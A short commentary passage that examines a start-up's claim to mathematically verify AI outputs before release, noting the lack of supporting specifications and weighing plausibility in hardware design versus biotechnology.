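Some companies now advertise mathematical proof. Midas, a New York start-up, has raised $10 million to build software that verifies AI outputs before anyone uses them. Its president says in BetaNews' *Midas wants AI systems to prove that confident-sounding responses are actually right* that results will be "proven before they are allowed through". The company also plans to verify models, training data and reasoning steps. The article describes the founders' mathematics medals and previous employers but gives no specification, theorem or test result to support the promise.

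How plausible it is depends on the product. Midas names hardware design as one of its first markets, where engineers already write formal specifications and prove that circuits meet them. Another is biotechnology, where customers would need to see how Midas had formalized a prose summary of a drug trial and which records it had trusted.
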